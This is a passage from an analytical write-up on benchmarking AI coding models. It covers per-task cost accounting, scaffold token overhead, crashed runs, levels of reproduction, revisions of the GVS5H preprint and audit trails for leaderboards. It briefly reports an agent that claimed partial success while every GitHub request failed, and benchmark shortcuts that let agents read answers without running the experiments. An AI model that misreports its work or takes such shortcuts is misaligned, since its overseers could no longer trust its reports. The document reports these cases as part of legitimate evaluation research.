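The ATLAS project compared costs on two different bases. Its README gives about $0.004 per task for ATLAS and about $0.066 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ATLAS figure covers only the electricity for a graphics card at home, and leaves out the price of the card and the roughly 19 minutes each task takes. The Claude figure is what Anthropic charges for access to its model, which has to cover hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity.

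Suppose the card costs $500 and runs day and night for three years before it wears out. It would process about 83,000 tasks, so the hardware would add 0.6 cents to the cost of each. ATLAS would then cost about one cent per task, which is more than double the README's figure but still far below Sonnet's.

Few people have 83,000 programming tasks to run. If the card runs for two hours a day, it completes about 6,900 tasks in three years, at a hardware cost of 7.2 cents per task. Electricity brings the total to 7.6 cents, slightly more than Sonnet costs. The card breaks even with Sonnet at about 8,100 tasks, or 2,550 hours of use. These figures exclude the rest of the computer, but someone who already owns a suitable card for gaming could reasonably leave out the hardware cost.

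The cost of waiting is harder to estimate because it depends on how the model is used. At 19 minutes per problem, one card would need almost eight days to run all 599 benchmark problems. A 19-minute wait may be fine for work that can run overnight, but a programmer who has to wait for each answer would lose time worth far more than six cents. A preprint should therefore report the time per problem next to the cost.

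Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing their locally run models at market rates. Readers could do the same for ATLAS if they had its token counts and a hosting provider's rate for Qwen3-14B.

### The scaffold's effect on the bill

A model's cost in one scaffold is a poor guide to its cost in another. Alier Forment and colleagues gave seven scaffolds the same small job of finding an issue in a repository, creating a branch, applying a supplied patch, committing it, opening a request to merge it and counting the files in a folder. They checked the repository afterward instead of trusting the agent's report. The median successful run took from 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal scaffold, to 288,808 in qwen-code. Output varied by a factor of only 1.7, so nearly all of the difference came from text that the scaffolds sent to the model.

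The largest difference was for a model with 27 billion parameters. It used 17,416 input tokens to finish the job in Tau, another minimal scaffold, and 2,418,828 in OpenAI's Codex, 139 times as many. In that run, Codex was also connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe outside tools to a model. The connection added descriptions of 44 tools to every request, and the model made 108 tool calls before it finished.

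The factor of 139 is an extreme and a poor basis for estimating a typical bill. It compares two single runs that differed in both the scaffold and the tool connection. Across 13 matched pairs of runs with and without MCP, the ratio of input tokens ranged from 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93, so it was unclear whether MCP usually costs more. Caching would also shrink the difference in dollars.

The differences were smaller on real repository repairs. In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds, but Kimi K3's token use varied by a factor of two between them. A preprint must therefore take the rival's score and token count from the same scaffold.

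Simple mistakes can distort cost figures without causing a visible error. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' scaffolds, the MCP connection was set up with the name of a password instead of the password itself, so GitHub refused every request. The agent kept working and reported partial success, and the run looked like an ordinary failure. If the researchers had counted it as one, failed runs would have made up more than 40% of MCP spending. After they fixed the connection and repeated the run, the share was 12.9%.

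### Runs that crash

When a provider's server fails in the middle of a run, the tester has to decide whether the run counts as a failure and whether its cost is included in the reported cost. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and calculated the cost per correct answer both ways. Starace's "realized" cost includes the cost of crashed runs and counts them as wrong, while the "happy-path" cost leaves them out.

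Whether the reported cost includes crashed runs matters most when crashes affect one side more than the other. A fault in how Anthropic's service reported errors stopped many runs of the Claude models but none of Google's or OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold cost $1.20 per correct answer on the harder questions with all runs included, and $0.97 without the runs affected by the fault. It was the most expensive combination either way.

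According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE counts a run that exceeds its time limit as a failure but leaves errors by the provider or the test equipment out of its scores. Datacurve also calculated Fable 5's pass rate without 73 of its 2,260 runs, which stopped when a US government directive suspended access to the model.

Leaving out crashed runs gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but if the fault is likely to recur, including them gives a cost closer to what a buyer will pay. A preprint can report both, but it shouldn't leave out the cheap setup's crashes while counting the frontier model's.

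A cost calculated carefully from logs can still differ from the invoice. Starace lists four causes: trial runs that were billed but left out of the results, tools that the provider runs without logging their use, different ways of counting cached tokens, and rejected requests that the provider may still charge for. Starace didn't compare the study's totals with the invoices, and so presents them as a rough guide to which setups are cheaper. If a preprint's authors paid for their runs, the simplest check is for them to publish the billed total next to the calculated one.

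The same study shows why the price per token is a bad substitute for a full cost calculation. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper than those of the larger Opus 4.7, but on the easier questions, Sonnet in a basic scaffold cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus cost $0.24, because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

### Scores at different budgets

A single score and a single cost give one point on a curve of score against cost. For most setups, changing the effort setting, the number of rounds or the number of drafts can raise or lower the cost per problem, and the better setup may change with the budget. METR's July 2026 report repeats a call by the researcher Noam Brown for benchmarks to publish the whole curve.

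For example, METR estimated in its own experiment that human experts spend about $2,500 worth of time for each 1% improvement in the small model's training speed. AI agents tend to be cheaper than people at first, but their progress slows sooner. METR calls the budget at which people catch up the "expenditure horizon", and found horizons between zero and about $3,000 after runs that cost over $10,000. The best agents might therefore look better than people if the two were compared only at $500, but would look worse if they were compared only at $10,000.

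METR's curves plot the best result so far, which can rise by luck alone. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 went up, but when METR retested the two models' final programs, neither was faster than the original.

Some coding leaderboards now publish costs at several settings. CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, lists a score and an average cost for most models at each effort level, according to Epoch AI. Cognition plots FrontierCode 2.0 scores against average cost per attempt, using list prices minus public discounts. Gao and colleagues applied no discounts, so their costs aren't directly comparable with Cognition's.

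GVS5H also charts cost against score, with one point for each of its 11 combinations of model and method. Five of them are on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other combination is both cheaper and at least as accurate. None of the five uses Fable 5. From cheapest to most expensive, they are GPT-5.6-Luna alone, GPT-5.6-Luna with GVS5H, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next alone, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H.

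Fable 5 ran at only one effort level. At a lower one, it might have scored almost as well for much less. A lower-effort run would probably shrink the price gap without closing it, because the cheap setup's cost of $5.76 per pass would cover only about 970 Fable 5 output tokens per problem, and Fable 5 used about 12,000. Scores for GVS5H after two, five and ten rounds would be more interesting, because they would show whether the later rounds are worth paying for. The released logs may be enough to estimate these scores without new runs.

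### Development cost

The formula at the start of this section gives the running cost, which a buyer pays for every problem. The cost of building the setup comes once, or again whenever a new model requires changes. It doesn't belong in the price per problem unless the preprint spreads it over a stated number of problems.

Building a test system and analysing its results with a coding agent can use many tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues used an agent for both tasks, and in eight days it read 1.66 billion tokens, about 97% of them from the cache, and wrote 3.8 million. These totals exclude the tokens used in the runs that the study measured. The researchers give no dollar figure because they paid through a subscription.

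For GVS5H, five passes of all 11 combinations cost about $860 at the preprint's prices. This excludes the earlier version of the scaffold, any unsuccessful designs and the researchers' time. A buyer can download the finished code for free, so these costs don't undermine the 9% claim. But adapting the code to the buyer's work would cost $1,200 if it took one engineer a day at $150 an hour. The cheap setup saves about 55 cents per problem compared with Fable 5, so the buyer would recover the $1,200 after roughly 2,200 problems. A team with 50 hard problems a month would need more than three and a half years.

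## Independent re-grading and re-running

People who report that they have reproduced a benchmark score may have spent an afternoon with a spreadsheet or several months collecting new problems. There are four levels of checking, and each can catch errors that the cheaper ones miss:

| Level | What the checker does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recompute | Calculates the published tables again from released data | Arithmetic errors, missing runs, wrong prices, unsuitable statistics | Every wrong verdict in the data |
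| 2. Re-grade | Scores the stored answers again | Grader faults, if the checker uses a different or repaired grader | Lucky runs, copied or memorized answers |
| 3. Re-run | Generates new answers with the authors' code | Luck, missing settings, dependence on one provider | Contamination, bugs in the code, tuning to these problems |
| 4. Rebuild | Writes the method again from its description and tries it on new problems | Contamination, tuning, bugs in the original code | Little, but a failure is hard to interpret |

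Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*). That paper follows the ACM, a professional society for computing, in calling a study a reproduction if a second team uses the first team's materials and a replication if the second team develops its own. By these definitions, a re-run is a reproduction and a rebuild is a replication.

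The first three levels can all confirm a false result. Under LiveCodeBench's original grader, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H and Fable 5 had equal scores. Recomputing those scores or re-grading the programs with the same grader would have produced the same tie. A complete re-run would probably have come close, because the input bug makes the grader fail the same style of program every time. A re-run also doesn't remove the effect of contamination, since a model that memorized a solution in training can usually produce it again.

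A rebuild on new problems avoids both errors. But if the score drops, the new problems may be harder, or the second team may have added a bug of its own. Starting with the levels that take the least work makes sense because they narrow down the possible causes.

### What a release must contain

How far a checker can go depends on what the authors release. Two average scores don't allow even a recomputation. Results for each problem do, and stored programs also allow a re-grade. To re-run or rebuild a setup, other people need to know exactly what it consisted of. By its authors' account, the GVS5H release covers most of the list:

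| A release should contain | What Gao and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Code | The scaffold and the corrected grader |
| Every prompt | In the code that sends them |
| Exact models and providers | One fixed service per model in the main runs, but only product names for the closed models |
| Settings | Output caps, reasoning effort and temperatures, from 0.2 for workers to 0.4 for brainstorming |
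| Every output, including failures | Stored answers from all passes |
| Token logs | Token counts and stop reasons for each call in the main runs, but not in some earlier ones |
| Problem identifiers | A fixed set of 100, selected by a rule that others can apply |

Closed models are the weakest point of a re-run because a provider can change the model behind a product name. The logs should therefore also include the date of each call and the exact model identifier the provider returned.

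Full outputs are much more useful than final programs alone. Gao and colleagues originally ran the single calls to Qwen3.8-27B with a cap of 250,000 output tokens, while the runs with GVS5H had a cap of 128,000. To make the two comparable, they cut each stored output at 128,000 tokens, extracted the program again and graded it. The model's score in the first version of the preprint fell from 65.6% to 63.0%. The shorter limit cut off 150 of the 500 outputs, but only 35 were left without a program, because the model had often already written one while reasoning. This check required no new model calls and would have been impossible with only the final programs. It should closely match a real run at the lower cap, since the model isn't told the limit.

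Many benchmark results come with little detail. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined SWE-bench's public leaderboard data and found a single usable model name for only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Some submissions listed the same model as "claude-sonnet-4" and others as "claude-4-sonnet". On another SWE-bench leaderboard, ten submissions included only the number of tasks solved, which rules out paired comparison.

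Benchmark papers can have similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, found no release tag, grader version or cost of running the models in the original SWE-bench paper. The SWE-bench paper predates most modern scaffolds, so its low score in the audit doesn't mean that newer papers are equally incomplete.

### What a re-run of GVS5H would cost

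As of early December 2026, nobody outside Persis Capital seems to have published a re-run of GVS5H, though one could exist under another name. Its scores therefore still come from the original group's runs.

One pass costs $5.76 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H and $61.11 for Fable 5, so five passes of the headline comparison would cost about $334. Adding five passes of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next alone, to measure the scaffold's effect, would bring the total to $348, almost 90% of it for Fable 5.

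A cheaper first stage could catch most serious problems for about $21:

1. Re-grade all the stored answers with a separately written grader, which needs no model calls.
2. Run one pass of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H and one without, for $8.49.
3. Run Fable 5 once on 20 randomly chosen problems, for about $12, and compare its solve rate, refusals and token use with the stored runs.

Gao and colleagues report averages of 93.0% with the scaffold and 84.2% without it. If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, the difference between one new pass and the average of five old ones has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.6 points. A new score of 89% or lower with the scaffold, or 80% or lower without it, would then be unlikely to occur by chance.

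The 20 problems for Fable 5 have to be chosen at random. If they were chosen because the two setups disagreed on them, the gap would tend to shrink in a re-run even if the original averages were right, because some of those disagreements were luck.

A full re-run would still not settle whether contamination affected the scores. In the earlier calculation, detecting a true gap of 2.6 points required about 300 problems with five passes each. The model calls for 300 new problems would cost about $1,000 at the preprint's prices, but finding that many new hard problems and writing good hidden tests for them would probably cost far more.

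### Two versions of one preprint

A claim can also change because its authors revise it. The August and September versions of the GVS5H preprint have different scores for the same setups:

| | Version 1, August 2026 | Version 2, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 9 | 11 |
| Models run with the current scaffold | 3 | 5 |
| Fable 5, single call | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with GVS5H | 85.0% | 88.0% |
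| Qwen3.8-27B with GVS5H | 86.4% | 92.4% |
| Cost of a pass, Qwen3.8-27B with GVS5H | $51.75 | $47.82 |
| Main comparison with Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Terra nearly matches it at a fifth of the price | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores slightly higher at 9% of the price |

Version 1 already included the fix for the input bug. Version 2 added the corrected answer keys, a lower price for Qwen3.8-27B and two more models, one of which became the new headline model.

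The evidence on GPT-5.6-Terra hardly changed. In both versions, the model trails Fable 5 by 2.4 points, and the deficit could be as large as 5.8 points. Its p-value rose from 0.59 to 0.88 because Holm's correction multiplied an uncorrected value of about 0.29 by two when there were three comparisons and by three when there were five.

Between the two versions, Qwen3.8-27B went from one point behind Fable 5 to two points ahead. Its score with GVS5H rose by 6.0 points, of which 2.6 came from the corrected answer keys. The other 3.4 points, equal to 17 of the 500 runs, must come from a difference in the runs, in how the programs were extracted or in the repair for the input bug. Without those 3.4 points, the model would score 89.0% and trail Fable 5 by 1.4 points. Anyone relying on Qwen3.8-27B's lead should compare the two versions' stored answers to find those 17 runs. The headline result for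 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can't be checked this way, because that model wasn't in version 1.

Revisions like these are normal and are one advantage of a preprint. Gao and colleagues found more errors, fixed them and published the new numbers within weeks, whereas a correction to a journal article can take much longer. It is more worrying when authors learn of a grader fault and never update their benchmark preprint.

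A citation has to name the preprint's version, because the results can change while the title and authors stay the same. In August, an article could correctly report that the scaffold brought two of three models close to Fable 5 but none past it. By the end of September, three of five models had passed it. Readers should also check which claims still hold after the revision. Both versions support the claim that a cheap model with GVS5H can come close to Fable 5 for much less money, but the best choice of cheap model changed once the group tested more of them.

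### Why honest re-runs differ

Two careful teams can run the same code and get different scores. The most familiar reason is random sampling, which affects some measures more than others. When Angermeir and colleagues ran one experiment on detecting security flaws 30 times, accuracy in one configuration stayed between 50% and 54%, but precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, ranged from 50% to 82%. A single re-run could therefore seem to confirm or refute the original precision by chance.

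Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Many companies host the same open model, and a gateway such as OpenRouter may send each request to a different host. Hosts often round the model's weights to a lower precision to save memory and computing power, which can change its answers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that two hosts with the same precision label can differ sharply in accuracy, and that the ranking of hosts can reverse from one task to another. A re-run should therefore use one named host, though its results may not apply to other hosts.

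In their earlier experiments through OpenRouter, Gao and colleagues used hosts that stalled, dropped connections or returned reasoning without an answer. One host advertised room for 262,000 tokens but stopped at about 32,000, which cut off 48 of 100 single calls to Qwen3.6-35B. A similar host would ruin a re-run of the headline comparison, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages about 58,000 tokens per problem in a single call.

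A quick test can find some unsuitable hosts before an expensive run. *Forty Questions* (2026) covered 104 OpenRouter endpoints, each one host's version of one of 14 open models. It asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared the replies with those from the same model's other hosts on the same day. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. The test can show that a host's model behaves unusually, but normal one-word answers are weak evidence that the host handles a 58,000-token reasoning run properly.

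Models can also become unavailable. During the replication described in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), Anthropic deprecated one of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers had to finish all their runs with it before the cutoff date. For GVS5H, others can rerun the Qwen models as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights, but they can run Fable 5 only while Anthropic offers it. After that, the stored answers will be the only evidence for Fable 5's score.

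The computer that runs the tests can also affect the results. A correct program that barely meets a time limit can fail on a slower machine, and differences in memory or processors can change an agent's score by several points, as in the Terminal-Bench experiment. Anyone re-running the benchmark should first re-grade some stored answers on the new machine. If the verdicts change, the cause is the machine or the grader, because the programs are the same.

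### Scores from third-party evaluators

Companies and research groups that test many models under their own rules are a useful check because they usually have no stake in a particular preprint. Vals AI, for example, scores Fable 5 at 89.78% on its version of LiveCodeBench, within one percentage point of the 90.4% from Gao and colleagues.

The two tests differ too much for their agreement to count as a replication. Vals AI used over 1,000 easy, medium and hard problems, while Gao and colleagues used 100 hard ones. Vals AI also has its own implementation of the benchmark, so its settings and grader may differ. Fable 5 wrote about 9,300 tokens per problem at Vals AI and 12,000 on LCB-100. The two tests also disagree on other models. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 85.9% at Vals AI and 80.8% in single calls on LCB-100, and Qwen3.8-27B's two scores were 17 points apart.

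The match for Fable 5 is therefore partly a coincidence. It makes a large error in that model's score less likely, but it can't confirm the cheap setup's 93.0%, because Vals AI did not run GVS5H.

Vals AI's table also shows GPT-5.6-Sol scoring 82.6%, below GPT-5.6-Terra, which is odd because Sol costs about twice as much per token. Sol may just be worse at contest problems. But LiveCodeBench's input bug affected the GPT-5.6 models most in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and if Vals AI's grader has the same bug, it could have affected both scores. Re-grading the stored programs would settle the question.

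On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could shift a score by up to 3.2 points, but the effect seems tiny. Without these tasks, GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench's own leaderboard would drop from 59.9% to 59.8%. Developers have also left out tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

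Epoch AI's own changes had a larger effect. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, which raised scores significantly. It then retested the key models and gave the benchmark a new version number. Its public changelog lists each later change and whether it should affect scores. Preprint authors could easily do the same. Anyone who quotes a rival's score from such an evaluator should give the benchmark version, because an old score could make the rival look much weaker than it is.

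### What reproduction studies have found

Broader studies suggest that many papers can't be re-run, so their scores can't be checked. Angermeir and colleagues reviewed 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to have complete code and data, but only five of those were usable. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500, and checked whether the published values fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They partly reproduced two papers and fully reproduced none.

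The size of the failures varied a lot. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but 15 new runs gave about 46% to 55%. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and it's unclear how much of the gap comes from that choice. For another paper, on a tool that reads computer logs, 25 of 32 values were within the expected range, and most of the others were close. One score that counted as a failure was 0.881, where the re-runs gave about 0.90. A reader who sees only that no paper could be fully reproduced might expect much worse results for that tool.

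Common obstacles included missing scripts, unspecified software versions and code that didn't work. Withdrawn models were the only major obstacle specific to commercial language models. The sample is small and covers a single provider, so it gives no reliable failure rate for coding benchmarks. But it shows that a link to a repository is weak evidence that other people can rerun the work.

Official badges were little help. Sixteen of the papers had an ACM badge for reusable materials, which reviewers award after examining them. A year later, eight of the 16 did not meet the badge's requirements, and may never have met them. Four sets of materials were incomplete, three didn't work and one lacked adequate instructions.

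Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, looked for similar obstacles in 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. Only 13.3% had none. The most common were legal or access restrictions (35.9%), missing or unusable code (35.5%) and missing version information (32.2%). Problems with code became less common after 2023, but the share of papers without proper version information rose to 41% in 2025. That trend is rough because the later papers come from only three top conferences. Half of the 34 papers with badges in 2025 also had version problems.

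Siddiq and colleagues examined the papers and their materials but did not rerun the experiments, so the other 86.7% are not failed reproductions. Using a proprietary model can itself count as an access restriction. By that standard, almost any comparison with a commercial frontier model has a problem, even if it is carefully documented.

*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) summarises earlier checks of systems that detect security flaws in software. In one check, researchers reproduced the reported results of seven of the eight systems with working code, using the original data, but only two performed as reported on different training and test data. A successful re-run therefore doesn't show that a preprint's setup will perform as well on a buyer's own problems.

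AI agents may make re-runs much faster. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent gets a scientific paper's code, data and basic instructions, and must run the code and answer questions about the results. On the corrected 39-task version, the best agent solved every task and the next four each solved 97.4%. In a small randomized experiment, the researchers also had people try to reproduce 20 papers, and help from an agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving may be larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

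These tasks are easier than checking an unfamiliar preprint because the benchmark includes only papers whose code is known to run. Of the original 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 had shortcuts that let an agent get the right number without running the experiment, such as an output file that already held the answer. An agent checking GVS5H could likewise read a score from the released results, so the checker should hide those results and inspect the agent's log.

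A failed attempt by an agent isn't conclusive either. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. In repeated runs with Codex, the agents were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and they were no more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

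Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to make outside checks routine. Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests have, what the testers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part alone.

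The rule would also apply to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE. It gave no rival's score and didn't describe how it had chosen and checked the tasks. Outsiders can't test such a claim at any of the four levels. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone with stored results could have recalculated a score without the faulty tasks.

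The main argument against the rule is its cost to small teams. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, worth about $60,000 at $150 an hour. That is roughly 70 times the model bill for all of GVS5H's main runs, and the student behind ATLAS couldn't have afforded it. If every team had to audit its benchmark before publishing a score, mostly large companies could publish, and they have the strongest interest in making their own models look good.

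Publishing outputs also puts more solutions on the web, where future models may train on them. And a formal requirement can be met without serious checking, as the ACM badges suggest. An audit trail helps only if someone reads it, as outsiders did when they found the leak in IQuest-Coder-V1.

These objections justify dividing the work, but they don't justify publishing a score alone. A benchmark needs only one thorough audit per version, and its maintainers, or the large companies that advertise with it, should pay for that audit and publish a verdict for each task. A small team can then upload its outputs, logs and exact versions, and use the published verdicts to calculate the second score. This might take a day if the team saved everything during the runs, but it can be impossible if it didn't.

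GVS5H already comes close to this standard. Gao and colleagues documented the faults they found and published scores before and after the corrections. They could also report a score that excludes the four problems with several valid answers, and list each model's training cutoff where its developer has published one. Neither addition would require another model call.
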